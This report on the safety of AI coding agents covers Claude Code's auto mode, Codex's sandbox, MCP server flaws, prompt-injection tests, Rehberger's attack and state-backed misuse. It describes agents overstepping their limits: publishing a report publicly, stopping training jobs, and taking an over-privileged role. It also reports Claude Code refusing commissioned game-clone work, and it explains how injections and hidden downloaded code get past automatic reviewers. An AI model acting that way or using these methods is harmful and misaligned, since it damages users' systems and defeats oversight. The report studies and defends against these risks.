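In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from users' own projects that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting records from a company's live database.

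Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level of severity. Unlike the testers' sessions, these involved real projects with real consequences.

However, the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto-mode ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 96 auto-mode sessions would have been seriously harmful, making auto mode the more dangerous of the two despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, seriously harmful sessions would have been about 2.6 times as common with manual approval.

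Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and for much of that period it worked only with certain models, so older models may have done more of the work in manual sessions. Early users of auto mode may also have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. On the other hand, a session in auto mode probably contains more actions, and so more chances for the agent to cause harm, which would make its lower rate more impressive.

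Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode prevented in its own offices. In one, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips. In the last, an employee asked it to set up permission to view bills, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. A tired user could easily approve any of these after a long run of harmless prompts. Anthropic selected these successes, so they don't show how many similar actions got through.

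### Where careful users still review by hand

Some of auto mode's keenest users still limit it or switch it off for certain work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses it for all his own coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks each action himself when a session can change the company's live systems. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so the limits they set are more informative than their enthusiasm.

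The exceptions are all hard to undo. A programmer can reverse a bad edit to a file, but usually can't easily recall an email or restore a deleted customer database. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users who approved everything by reflex are probably safer with auto mode as the new default, but those who read every prompt on an important system may be less safe unless they notice the change and switch back to Manual.

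People in bypass mode have the most to gain from the new default, since even an imperfect reviewer is better than none, but they are the least likely to be moved to it. The update automatically switched only people who had never changed the setting, many of whom were still approving actions by hand. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some got a one-time message inviting them to switch. The default may still reduce bypassing over time, because new users who are never worn down by prompts have less reason to turn every check off.

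### How Codex handles the same problem

OpenAI relied on a sandbox sooner than Anthropic did. Before mid-2025, several months before Claude Code had a sandbox, Codex had three settings, which *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) translates into their modern equivalents. "Suggest" required approval before the agent changed files, "auto-edit" let it work in the project's folder and ask when it needed more, and "full-auto" let it work there without asking.

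OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the current defaults for Codex on a user's computer. The agent has no network access and can change files only in the active project. It can edit files and run commands within those limits without asking, but it has to ask before going beyond them. In the shop example it would not ask at any point, while Claude Code's original default would have asked three times.

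Fewer prompts did not solve the problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) described habits at OpenAI much like those of Claude Code's users. People switched to Full Access, the Codex setting with no limits, or approved commands they did not fully understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python", and one had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all the checks turned off.

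OpenAI's figures from internal use suggest why. In one example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have stopped the work to wait for a person, but OpenAI instead sent those requests to its automatic reviewer, Auto-review, which approved 713. Of the seven it refused, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

| Safeguard | Claude Code | Codex |
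|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the user's computer | October 2025, optional | Before mid-2025, now on by default |
| Automatic reviewer | Late March 2026 | Late April 2026 |
| Who reviews by default | The automatic reviewer, from 14 August 2026 | The user |

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone turns on Auto-review. OpenAI has kept tightening the sandbox. In August 2026 it removed the `--full-auto` command-line option, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). On Linux, Codex also began to block access to a file whenever it can't determine whether the rules allow it. By November the sandbox enforced its limits on Mac, Linux and Windows computers, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

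Codex's default sandbox works however tired the user is, but the user still has to judge each request to leave it. Claude Code's default reviewer isn't affected by fatigue, but it can misjudge an action, and no fixed boundary limits the damage unless the user has turned the sandbox on. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings for the company's own staff that require the sandbox, turn on Auto-review and let the agent connect without approval only to expected addresses.

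Each company was first with one of the safeguards, so it is hard to say that either set the standard for the other. OpenAI's reviewer appeared a month after Anthropic's, but OpenAI tested it on records of its agents' work from March 2026, so the project was probably under way when Anthropic released auto mode. Zhou at Nuro had started building something similar before either was available. His version sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out.

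## Security flaws and misuse of connected agents

Reviewing each action separately can miss dangers that come from an agent's combination of connections. Suppose the online shop's agent can read the customer database and the complaints that strangers post on GitHub, and can also send email. A stranger could post a complaint telling the agent to email them customers' details, and the agent might do it. This is prompt injection, which OpenAI's testers found to be a risk of ChatGPT plugins in 2023.

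Prompt injection works because the programmer's request and text written by a stranger reach the model in the same context window, and models can't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from those they shouldn't. Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

### Three connections that are dangerous together

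The shop's agent has the three features that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining. It has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Without the database, the agent would have nothing private to give away. If it read only text from the shop's own staff, strangers couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't contact anyone outside the shop, the customers' details would stay there. Almost any tool that contacts the internet, not just email, can send data out.

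The rule is about data theft, but an agent that reads outside text and can delete files could do serious damage without access to private data or an internet connection.

A company that controls a whole product can remove one of the three features. Willison lists flaws of this kind in more than a dozen products from 2023 to 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude app. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. With MCP, a user can connect servers from three companies, each of which supplies one of the features. Each server may be safe alone, and none of the companies can see the combination. GitHub's MCP server had all three features by itself, because it could read public issues, read private code and publish changes.

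### How a shared protocol spreads flaws and fixes

If ten applications each have their own connector to a database, a mistake in one connector affects one application. With MCP, all ten can use the same server, so a mistake in it can affect all of them, and one repair can fix it for all of them. The repair helps only if the server's owner makes it and users receive it. In 2025 Guo and colleagues found that only 40.9% of the servers they analysed had been updated within the previous 90 days.

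Servers also share software libraries. Most of the Java servers in the study use a framework named Spring, so a flaw in Spring could affect them all. Shared libraries can also improve security. Python and TypeScript servers commonly use libraries that check incoming data, while developers of Go and Rust servers usually have to write those checks themselves.

Protocol changes also take time to spread. The stricter authorisation rules of July 2026 protect users only once both the client and the login service follow them, and authorisation remains optional.

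### The September 2026 census

Kraishan searched the official registry for security flaws as well as dead listings. Kraishan could fetch source code from GitHub for 14,353 of the servers, and used a program to search it for 31 patterns that often indicate a flaw. The program flagged at least one serious problem in 11.14% of the servers.

The most common flaw was exposure to the network without authentication, which the program flagged in 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. These servers accepted connections from any network, switched authentication off or took requests from any website. A stranger who can reach such a server may be able to use its tools without logging in.

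Pattern matching raises false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 flagged cases of each kind of flaw by hand. For network exposure, 30 of the 42 were real, which lowers the share from 9.57% to a corrected 6.83%.

| Serious flaw | Servers flagged | Real cases out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Passes a user's token on to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
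| Could let outside input run as a command | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |

Few servers had more than one kind of flaw, so the three corrected shares combine to roughly 7.6%, or about 1,090 servers. Command flaws are probably about a third as common as token flaws, but without the correction they would look more common.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add flaws that the program missed. To estimate those, Kraishan read 120 files that the program had passed as clean and found a real flaw in two. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of the 248,817 files the program read would contain a missed flaw. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the missed flaws could be concentrated in a few servers, but the true share could be well above 7.6%.

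It could also be lower in practice, because Kraishan did not run the servers or try to break into them. A server that accepts connections from any network, for example, is much safer behind a company firewall. One person did all the checking by hand, and a third of the registry had no code to examine.

The program found no cases of tool poisoning, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Security researchers have often demonstrated this attack, and the program could have missed a carefully disguised version. Insecure settings were far more common. Kraishan traces most of the exposed servers to a few that are the easiest choice in current server templates and frameworks, so safer templates could prevent many of these flaws in new servers.

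GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, had almost no relationship with the number of flaws in a server. A more useful warning sign was an old method of connecting over the web, which the protocol has since deprecated, though that did not fix the servers already built on it. The program flagged a serious problem in 44% of the servers that listed the old method, compared with 12% of those that listed its replacement.

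### Servers that change after people install them

A server can also change after a user decides to trust it. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. In 51.1% of them, the owner had changed the description, the software packages or the web address in the registry. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

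Many of these changes were probably harmless. Owners rewrote the descriptions of 36.4% of the servers, perhaps often just to improve the wording. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved to a web address on a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools, so these figures omit changes to what the tools do. Checking a server only at installation gives limited protection. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

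Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious flaw. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both the changes and the flaws, in which case frequent silent changes would be a warning sign that is easy to check. Kraishan also proposes that the registry record tool descriptions and that a new host require the user's consent.

### Anthropic's test of prompt injection

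Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare its agent with OpenAI's. Anthropic's agent did better, and Anthropic published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

Auto mode has two defences against prompt injection. It scans the results of tool calls for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. It also checks whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for.

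Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

| Models | With the automatic reviewer | Without permission checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
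| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts per model, the Codex figures work out to 42 successful attacks with OpenAI's reviewer and 137 without it, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude average of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

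Both agents used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs instead of the companies' own browser extensions, so the comparison left out the protections built into those extensions. Anthropic cautions that the results measure the underlying models more than the full products. OpenAI's model did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots.

Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced them for the first time. A real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current model. The ten attempts at each scenario were also very similar, so the 720 failures are weaker evidence than 720 independent failures would be. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would still be consistent with about 4% of such attacks working at least once in ten tries.

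The test used the versions of both products available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI had updated its automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the results. Both companies have released newer models since.

In a separate, harder test of the reviewer, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Still, the reviewer can miss an attack that the agent itself doesn't resist.

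### An attack that the test did not cover

After the results came out, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team joked that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) doubted that auto mode could protect users from harmful software packages whose installation instructions look normal.

Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that made Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, run hostile code hidden among downloaded files. The attack worked about 80% of the time. According to Willison (2026), the agent sometimes noticed the problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic responded that Claude Code was working as designed (Constantin, 2026).

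Rehberger's result is compatible with the test by Trajectory Labs. His 80% is the success rate of one attack he developed against this target, while the 0% covers 72 attacks tuned against an older model. The attacks may also differ in kind. A reader pointed out to Willison that Rehberger's agent never followed planted instructions. It ran an ordinary program without detecting that one of the downloaded files would change what the program did. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

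Rehberger and Willison both conclude that unattended agents need a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside it. Users could already have limited the damage by turning on Claude Code's sandbox.

### Criminals and spies who used Claude Code

Some people try to use Claude Code to harm others. They often have to jailbreak the model first, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.

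Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and how much to demand, although people still directed the operation. Anthropic banned the accounts, built an automated screening tool and gave technical details to the authorities.

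Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a more automated case. Anthropic was highly confident that a group backed by the Chinese state was responsible. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

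The group used Claude Code to run the operation and MCP to connect it to existing open-source security tools. The group could probably have used the shell instead of MCP.

Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic first reported that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

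### Doubts about the espionage report

Security researchers mainly objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that the company published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to find out whether the same attackers have reached them. Murray also finds the AI's exact role unclear and the success rate low, though he expects AI-assisted attacks to continue.

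Others were harsher. The researcher Daniel Card, quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the report "a marketing stunt". According to the technology site The Stack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published such models, so LeCun had an interest in the question too.

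The lack of evidence is a stronger objection than Anthropic's possible motives. Anthropic may well have had good reasons to keep some details private, but outsiders have only its word for the 80–90% figure. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included technical indicators in a report on suspected AI use by another China-linked group, so it was possible to publish more. Anthropic's next major report on misuse, in September 2026, included sections of indicators.

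### Whether running the product helped to stop the attacks

Anthropic uses the espionage case to defend releasing such models. It argues that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the case.

Anthropic's account also supports the narrower argument that running the product let the company detect and stop the campaign. The attackers' requests passed through Anthropic's systems, where staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If the group had used an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have seen the requests.

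This is a good argument for a safety-minded company to run models, but a weaker one for releasing Claude Code, because Anthropic could also have seen requests to Claude from a competitor's harness. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 80% had misused Claude Code, according to its own analysis. But *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that attackers posed about the same risk whether they used Claude Code, the chat application or direct access to the model. The 80% figure also doesn't show that Claude Code attracts attackers, since Anthropic does not say what share of its ordinary users have the product.

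The analysis also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but more attackers were also using the models inside networks they had already broken into.

Claude Code had been available for nearly seven months when Anthropic detected the espionage. If its release brought capable coding agents forward by at most three months, the group could probably have used a similar agent by then. The earlier release may still have given attackers more time to practise, though it also gave Anthropic more time to learn how to catch them.

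Detection did not prevent every break-in or stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state groups, criminals and lone individuals now run attacks in much the same way, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of the 2025 set-up. Anthropic can ban people who connect that software to Claude, but it can't see those who connect it to another company's model.

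## Why the protocol is open and Claude Code is proprietary

Anthropic released MCP as open source, so attackers can build it into their own software without the company's permission. Claude Code is proprietary, and Anthropic sets the terms for using it.

### Which parts are open

An open-source licence lets anyone read, change and pass on a program, usually even as part of a product they sell. Anthropic released MCP's specification and development kits under the permissive MIT licence. The project later began moving to Apache 2.0, which also grants rights to contributors' patents on the code. OpenAI or Google can therefore put MCP in a paid product without asking Anthropic or paying it.

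Agent Skills, the format that Anthropic opened in December 2025, is mostly a way of arranging a folder. A skill needs one text file, `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a short description. The agent loads only those two at first and reads the rest when a task requires it, so a rival needs little code to support the format. OpenAI's *Open Source* lists a public collection of skills for Codex. Individual skills can still be proprietary. Anthropic published its skills for making Word and Excel files with the code visible but all rights reserved.

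The Claude Agent SDK lets other software run Claude Code's loop. Anthropic put the Python version's own code under the MIT licence, but the SDK works by starting the proprietary Claude Code program.

Claude Code has a public GitHub page, but Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) found only documentation, examples and plugins there. The agent itself comes as a compiled program, which people can't easily read. Anthropic lets other companies install Claude Code in their products if they don't modify it or remove any of its login methods. They also can't resell Claude usage, so each customer needs their own account or key.

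OpenAI has opened much more of its agent. It publishes Codex CLI under Apache 2.0, and its list of open components also includes the development kit and the App Server, which lets other programs control the agent. The Codex extension for code editors and the web version are closed. Open Source For You's *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Harness Framework* dates the opening of the harness to 20 August 2026, but OpenAI had already listed the same parts as open in May.

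Google has moved towards a closed product. Gemini CLI is still under Apache 2.0, but people with personal accounts have not been able to sign in to it since 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google directs them to its Antigravity products, while business subscribers keep their access. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* found in October that individuals could still use Gemini CLI with a free key, though one task used up a day's allowance for one model.

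| Product | Source code | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Open | None on who may build it into a product |
| Claude Code | Closed | Others may install it but not modify it |
| Codex CLI | Open (Apache 2.0) | OpenAI's models cost money to use |
| Gemini CLI | Open (Apache 2.0) | Closed to personal Google accounts |
| Antigravity CLI | Closed | Google controls the program |

Google said this was because users now needed several agents working together. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Antigravity CLI uses the same harness as Google's desktop application, so an improvement to one reaches the other. FOSS Force (2026) objected that Google was nudging open-source users towards a proprietary "upgrade". An open licence doesn't oblige a company to keep serving its users, but it lets others continue the work. Alibaba had already built Qwen Code from Gemini CLI, and Google can't take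 that code back.

### Why give a protocol away

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company gains when its product's complements are cheap and common. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to software in 2002 to explain why companies that sell one kind of software pay to develop another and give it away.

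Connectors are a complement to AI models. Suppose the online shop would pay up to $100 a month for an agent that can look up its discount rates, and a custom connector costs $60 a month to maintain. That leaves at most $40 for the model. If a shared MCP server costs $5 a month instead, the shop could pay up to $95 for the model. Competition between AI companies would probably let the shop keep much of the saving, but more shops would find an agent worth buying.

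OpenAI and Google also benefit when connectors cost less to build, but Anthropic had a particular reason to share the protocol, because far fewer people used its chat application than used ChatGPT. A connector format that worked only with Claude would have attracted few developers, whereas a shared one lets Claude use servers that people write mainly for ChatGPT users. Trying the idea also took little work, since two people built the first version in a few months.

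Rivals could accept the protocol because adopting it gave Anthropic little power over them. Requests go from the host to the server without passing through Anthropic, and the host's owner keeps the customers, the payments and the decision about when to ask for approval. If Anthropic had later changed the protocol to favour Claude, its rivals could have kept the old version and developed it themselves. That protection seems to have been enough at first, since OpenAI committed to MCP in March 2025, almost nine months before Anthropic handed the protocol to a neutral foundation.

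### Why keep the harness

A programmer who has set up Claude Code has project notes, hooks and permission rules that work there, and habits that are harder to transfer to another tool. Claude is also the default model. Each new task therefore tends to bring Anthropic more revenue, even when a competitor's model would do just as well.

But a harness is also a complement to a model, so the same reasoning could support giving it away. OpenAI gives away the Codex harness and charges for its models. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released its own harness under the MIT licence, and users can replace any part of it, including the model, according to the newsletter writer rickhigh. The more profitable choice may depend on a company's position. Claude Code was already popular, so Anthropic had more to lose by making it easy to copy, while a challenger could use an open harness to win over developers.

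Although Claude Code is proprietary, its users aren't limited to Anthropic's models. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes programmers who run it with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. These programmers use Anthropic's harness but pay another company for the model.

The accidental release of Claude Code's source gave some evidence of how much the code's secrecy is worth. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets programmers turn the compressed program back into readable code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that copies of the whole code appeared on GitHub within hours. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) confirmed the leak in Fortune the same day.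 Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and told TechSpot that the file exposed no sensitive customer data.

*Inside Claude Code* reports that users had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic could remove it. Anthropic's removal notices also affected people who had copied only the public documentation. Cherny called this unintentional, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source*. Within a day, criminals were using fake copies of the leaked code to spread password-stealing software, Trend Micro found.

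The leak does not seem to have hurt the business. If Huxiu's figure for June is right, Claude Code's revenue grew several-fold in the months around it. Copyright still prevented competitors from selling the leaked code, so the leak was not the same as an open release. The outcome does fit the finding that strong models do about as well in a plain loop as in a more elaborate harness. If the harness adds little to the model's ability, its source contains few secrets that a competitor needs.

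### The dispute over outside harnesses

Anthropic's subscriptions have caused more conflict than its source code. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, while a developer who connects to Claude through the API pays for each token. In January 2026, outside harnesses such as OpenCode suddenly stopped working with Claude subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, they had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team gave technical instability as the main reason for the block.

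Anthropic lifted the account bans that the block had triggered but kept the restriction. OpenAI then worked with OpenCode on a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog's history of the dispute, quotes David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, calling Anthropic's policy a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". It also describes Google restricting subscribers for similar use in February.

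Anthropic next targeted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people leave running all day. From 4 April, subscribers had to pay separately to use it with Claude, according to an Anthropic email quoted in *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, The Decoder reports. OpenClaw's creator complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its closed harness and then locked out the open one. TechDefused notes that he had by then joined Anthropic's main competitor, so he was not a neutral critic. However, Anthropic did not directly answer the charge.

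In May Anthropic offered a compromise. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes it as bringing back support for outside agents, with their use metered against a separate credit. The monthly credit would have been $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its customers that the separate credit would apply even when they ran Claude Code itself inside Zed. Many subscribers protested, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

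Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Since October, its Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions have included API credits, and the Agent SDK still draws on a subscriber's ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The pause also applied to outside applications. But in November, Anthropic's legal terms still forbade developers to offer a Claude login in their own products or to send customers' requests through subscriptions, so an outside developer can't safely build a business on subscriptions.

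Anthropic's concern about cost is credible. A person might send a few hundred prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests, and Anthropic was short of computing power. Harnesses also differ greatly in how much computing power they use, as the earlier comparison of OpenCode with goose showed.

Cost doesn't explain the whole policy. Someone who runs five copies of Claude Code overnight may use more computing power than someone who asks OpenClaw a few questions, and a token limit would apply to both in the same way. Anthropic's rule depended partly on which harness the customer chose, so it protected Claude Code's position as well as Anthropic's budget. Customers could still pay the API price and use any harness, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) points out. The dispute was over a discount that could be very large for heavy users.

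### Speed and control

An open protocol can spread without further effort from its creator, because any company that wants it can add it, but the creator can't recall it. If Anthropic had discovered a serious design flaw in MCP in late 2025, it could have published a better version, but existing servers would have kept running the old one until their owners updated them. The spies who used MCP in 2025 lost their Claude accounts, but nobody could have stopped them from using the protocol.

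Keeping Claude Code closed probably slowed the spread of coding agents very little. Aider and SWE-agent were already open source when it came out, and OpenAI released its own open agent seven weeks later. People also don't need Claude Code's source code to install it. The licence mainly stopped other companies from building modified versions, the way Alibaba modified Gemini CLI.

A closed product lets its owner change what millions of people use. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default, and again in autumn 2026, when Claude Code began refusing to help recreate existing games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaints that the rule allowed no exemption and blocked work that clients had commissioned. Anthropic confirmed the new limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code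 limits to prevent game cloning*. A company could introduce a safety rule just as quickly, although the game rule had little to do with dangerous agents.

Much of that control comes from running the model, however. OpenAI can change how its models respond to every copy of Codex, including modified ones, because the requests still go to its servers. It can't stop someone from removing the permission prompts from a modified copy. But Claude Code's users can already skip its permission prompts through bypass mode, so the closed source adds little protection for them.

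Closed source has a clearer drawback for people who want to check the safeguards. A researcher can read how Codex decides whether a command may leave the sandbox, suggest a fix and reuse the code in another agent. With Claude Code, researchers mostly have to infer the rules from its behaviour. Testing that behaviour can still uncover serious problems, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode did, and Anthropic has published its sandbox code. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an update has weakened a check. The leak briefly gave them a fuller view, including references to KAIROS, an unreleased feature that would keep an agent running in the background while its user was away.

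### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic is taking the same open approach with machines. On 27 August 2026 it previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared way for agents to operate laboratory instruments, factory equipment and robots. The standard began as a collaboration with Janelia, an American biology research centre.

Most laboratory devices have their own software and can't communicate with one another, so specialists write custom connections, as programmers did for AI tools before MCP. MHS gives each device a driver, software that translates between a computer and a machine, with simple commands such as "read the temperature" and "set the temperature". The device's owner adds facts that the code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists the device's functions, the settings an agent can adjust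 and the safety limits. An agent can then operate the device through MCP, the command line or its own programs. Anthropic designed the standard to work with any company's model.

Suppose a heater's owner sets a limit of 60 degrees, and the agent misreads a protocol and tries to set it to 90. If the driver enforces the limit, the heater stays at or below 60 whatever the agent tries to set. This protection depends on the owner choosing good limits, and a procedure can be dangerous even when every step is permitted.

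Anthropic reports that MHS cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran experiments on how cells or chemicals respond to different doses about three times faster than before, using instruments on three incompatible computers. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in the samples were physical problems, not software bugs. Anthropic chose the partners behind these examples, and noze's *Model Hardware Standard* points out that laboratories already had shared standards for their instruments, so some of this work might have gone ahead without MHS.

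Anthropic published MCP to everyone at once, and the protocol gained a standard login four months later. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reports that only a limited group has access to MHS while Anthropic develops safety features with them. Anthropic plans to open-source the standard later and publish what it learned about using it safely.

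Waiting makes sense because a mistake with a robot arm can injure someone and because Anthropic can still change the standard while few people depend on it. But in the meantime, most outside researchers can't examine the standard, and Anthropic's partners get a head start. It may also be too late for large changes by the time of the open release. Amazon, Universal Robots and the instrument maker Tecan are already adding support or planning to, and each product built on the preview will make a redesign harder.

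## The case for a safety-focused developer building agent infrastructure

The norm-setting argument favours building early as well as carefully, so someone who accepts it could defend both the immediate open release of MCP and the limited preview of the Model Hardware Standard. No single Anthropic document sets out the argument in full for agents, but several contain parts of it.

### What Anthropic has written

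In 2023 Anthropic wrote that safety research alone would not be enough, and that it also wanted an organisation able to put new research into real systems quickly. If advanced AI turned out to be dangerous but manageable, it expected its main contribution to be finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading those methods. The statement did not discuss agents or explain why other companies would take up Anthropic's methods. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the statement, Matuschak asked whether other labs would pay any attention to the company's safety work, and why.

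Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", which he described in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) as pushing other companies to do the right thing "by setting an example". He mainly pointed to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic funded this research for years without any commercial use for it and published the results. Other companies then started similar teams, he said, some because they were inspired and others because they worried about looking less responsible. Recruitment also helped, because he encouraged people who joined Anthropic for this work to say so to the companies they had turned down. Each time rivals catch up, Anthropic loses an advantage and has to find a new way to lead.

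Neither text mentions MCP. Anthropic has explained the protocol in its launch announcement, in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, in its announcement of the donation, in a 2026 letter to the US standards agency NIST, and in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026).

| Date | Document | Reasons it gives for the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Launch announcement | Better answers from models and less work on connectors, with one use of the word "secure" |
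| August 2025 | Framework for agents | Users can control which tools Claude reaches |
| December 2025 | Donation announcement | Neutrality and openness, with one remark about a secure ecosystem |
| March 2026 | Letter to NIST | Companies compete on good models and safe products instead of on exclusive connections |
| April 2026 | *Trustworthy agents in practice* | Developers can design security into shared infrastructure once |

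The launch announcement is almost entirely about usefulness. The clearest safety reason for making the protocol open appeared about seventeen months later. When Anthropic donated the protocol, its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said in the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement that MCP had begun as an internal fix for a problem Anthropic's own teams faced. On the Model Context Protocol Blog, the maintainers gave vendor neutrality and long-term independence as the reasons for the donation. Anthropic may have had a safety reason long before it published one, but if safety had been a main aim in 2024, the first version would probably have included a standard for deciding who could use a remote server.

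### The argument in five steps

Put together, these documents suggest the following argument, though Anthropic has not published it in this form:

1. Capable agents are coming whether or not Anthropic builds them.
2. Companies that build the infrastructure early set defaults that later products inherit.
3. A safety-focused company chooses safer defaults than another early builder would.
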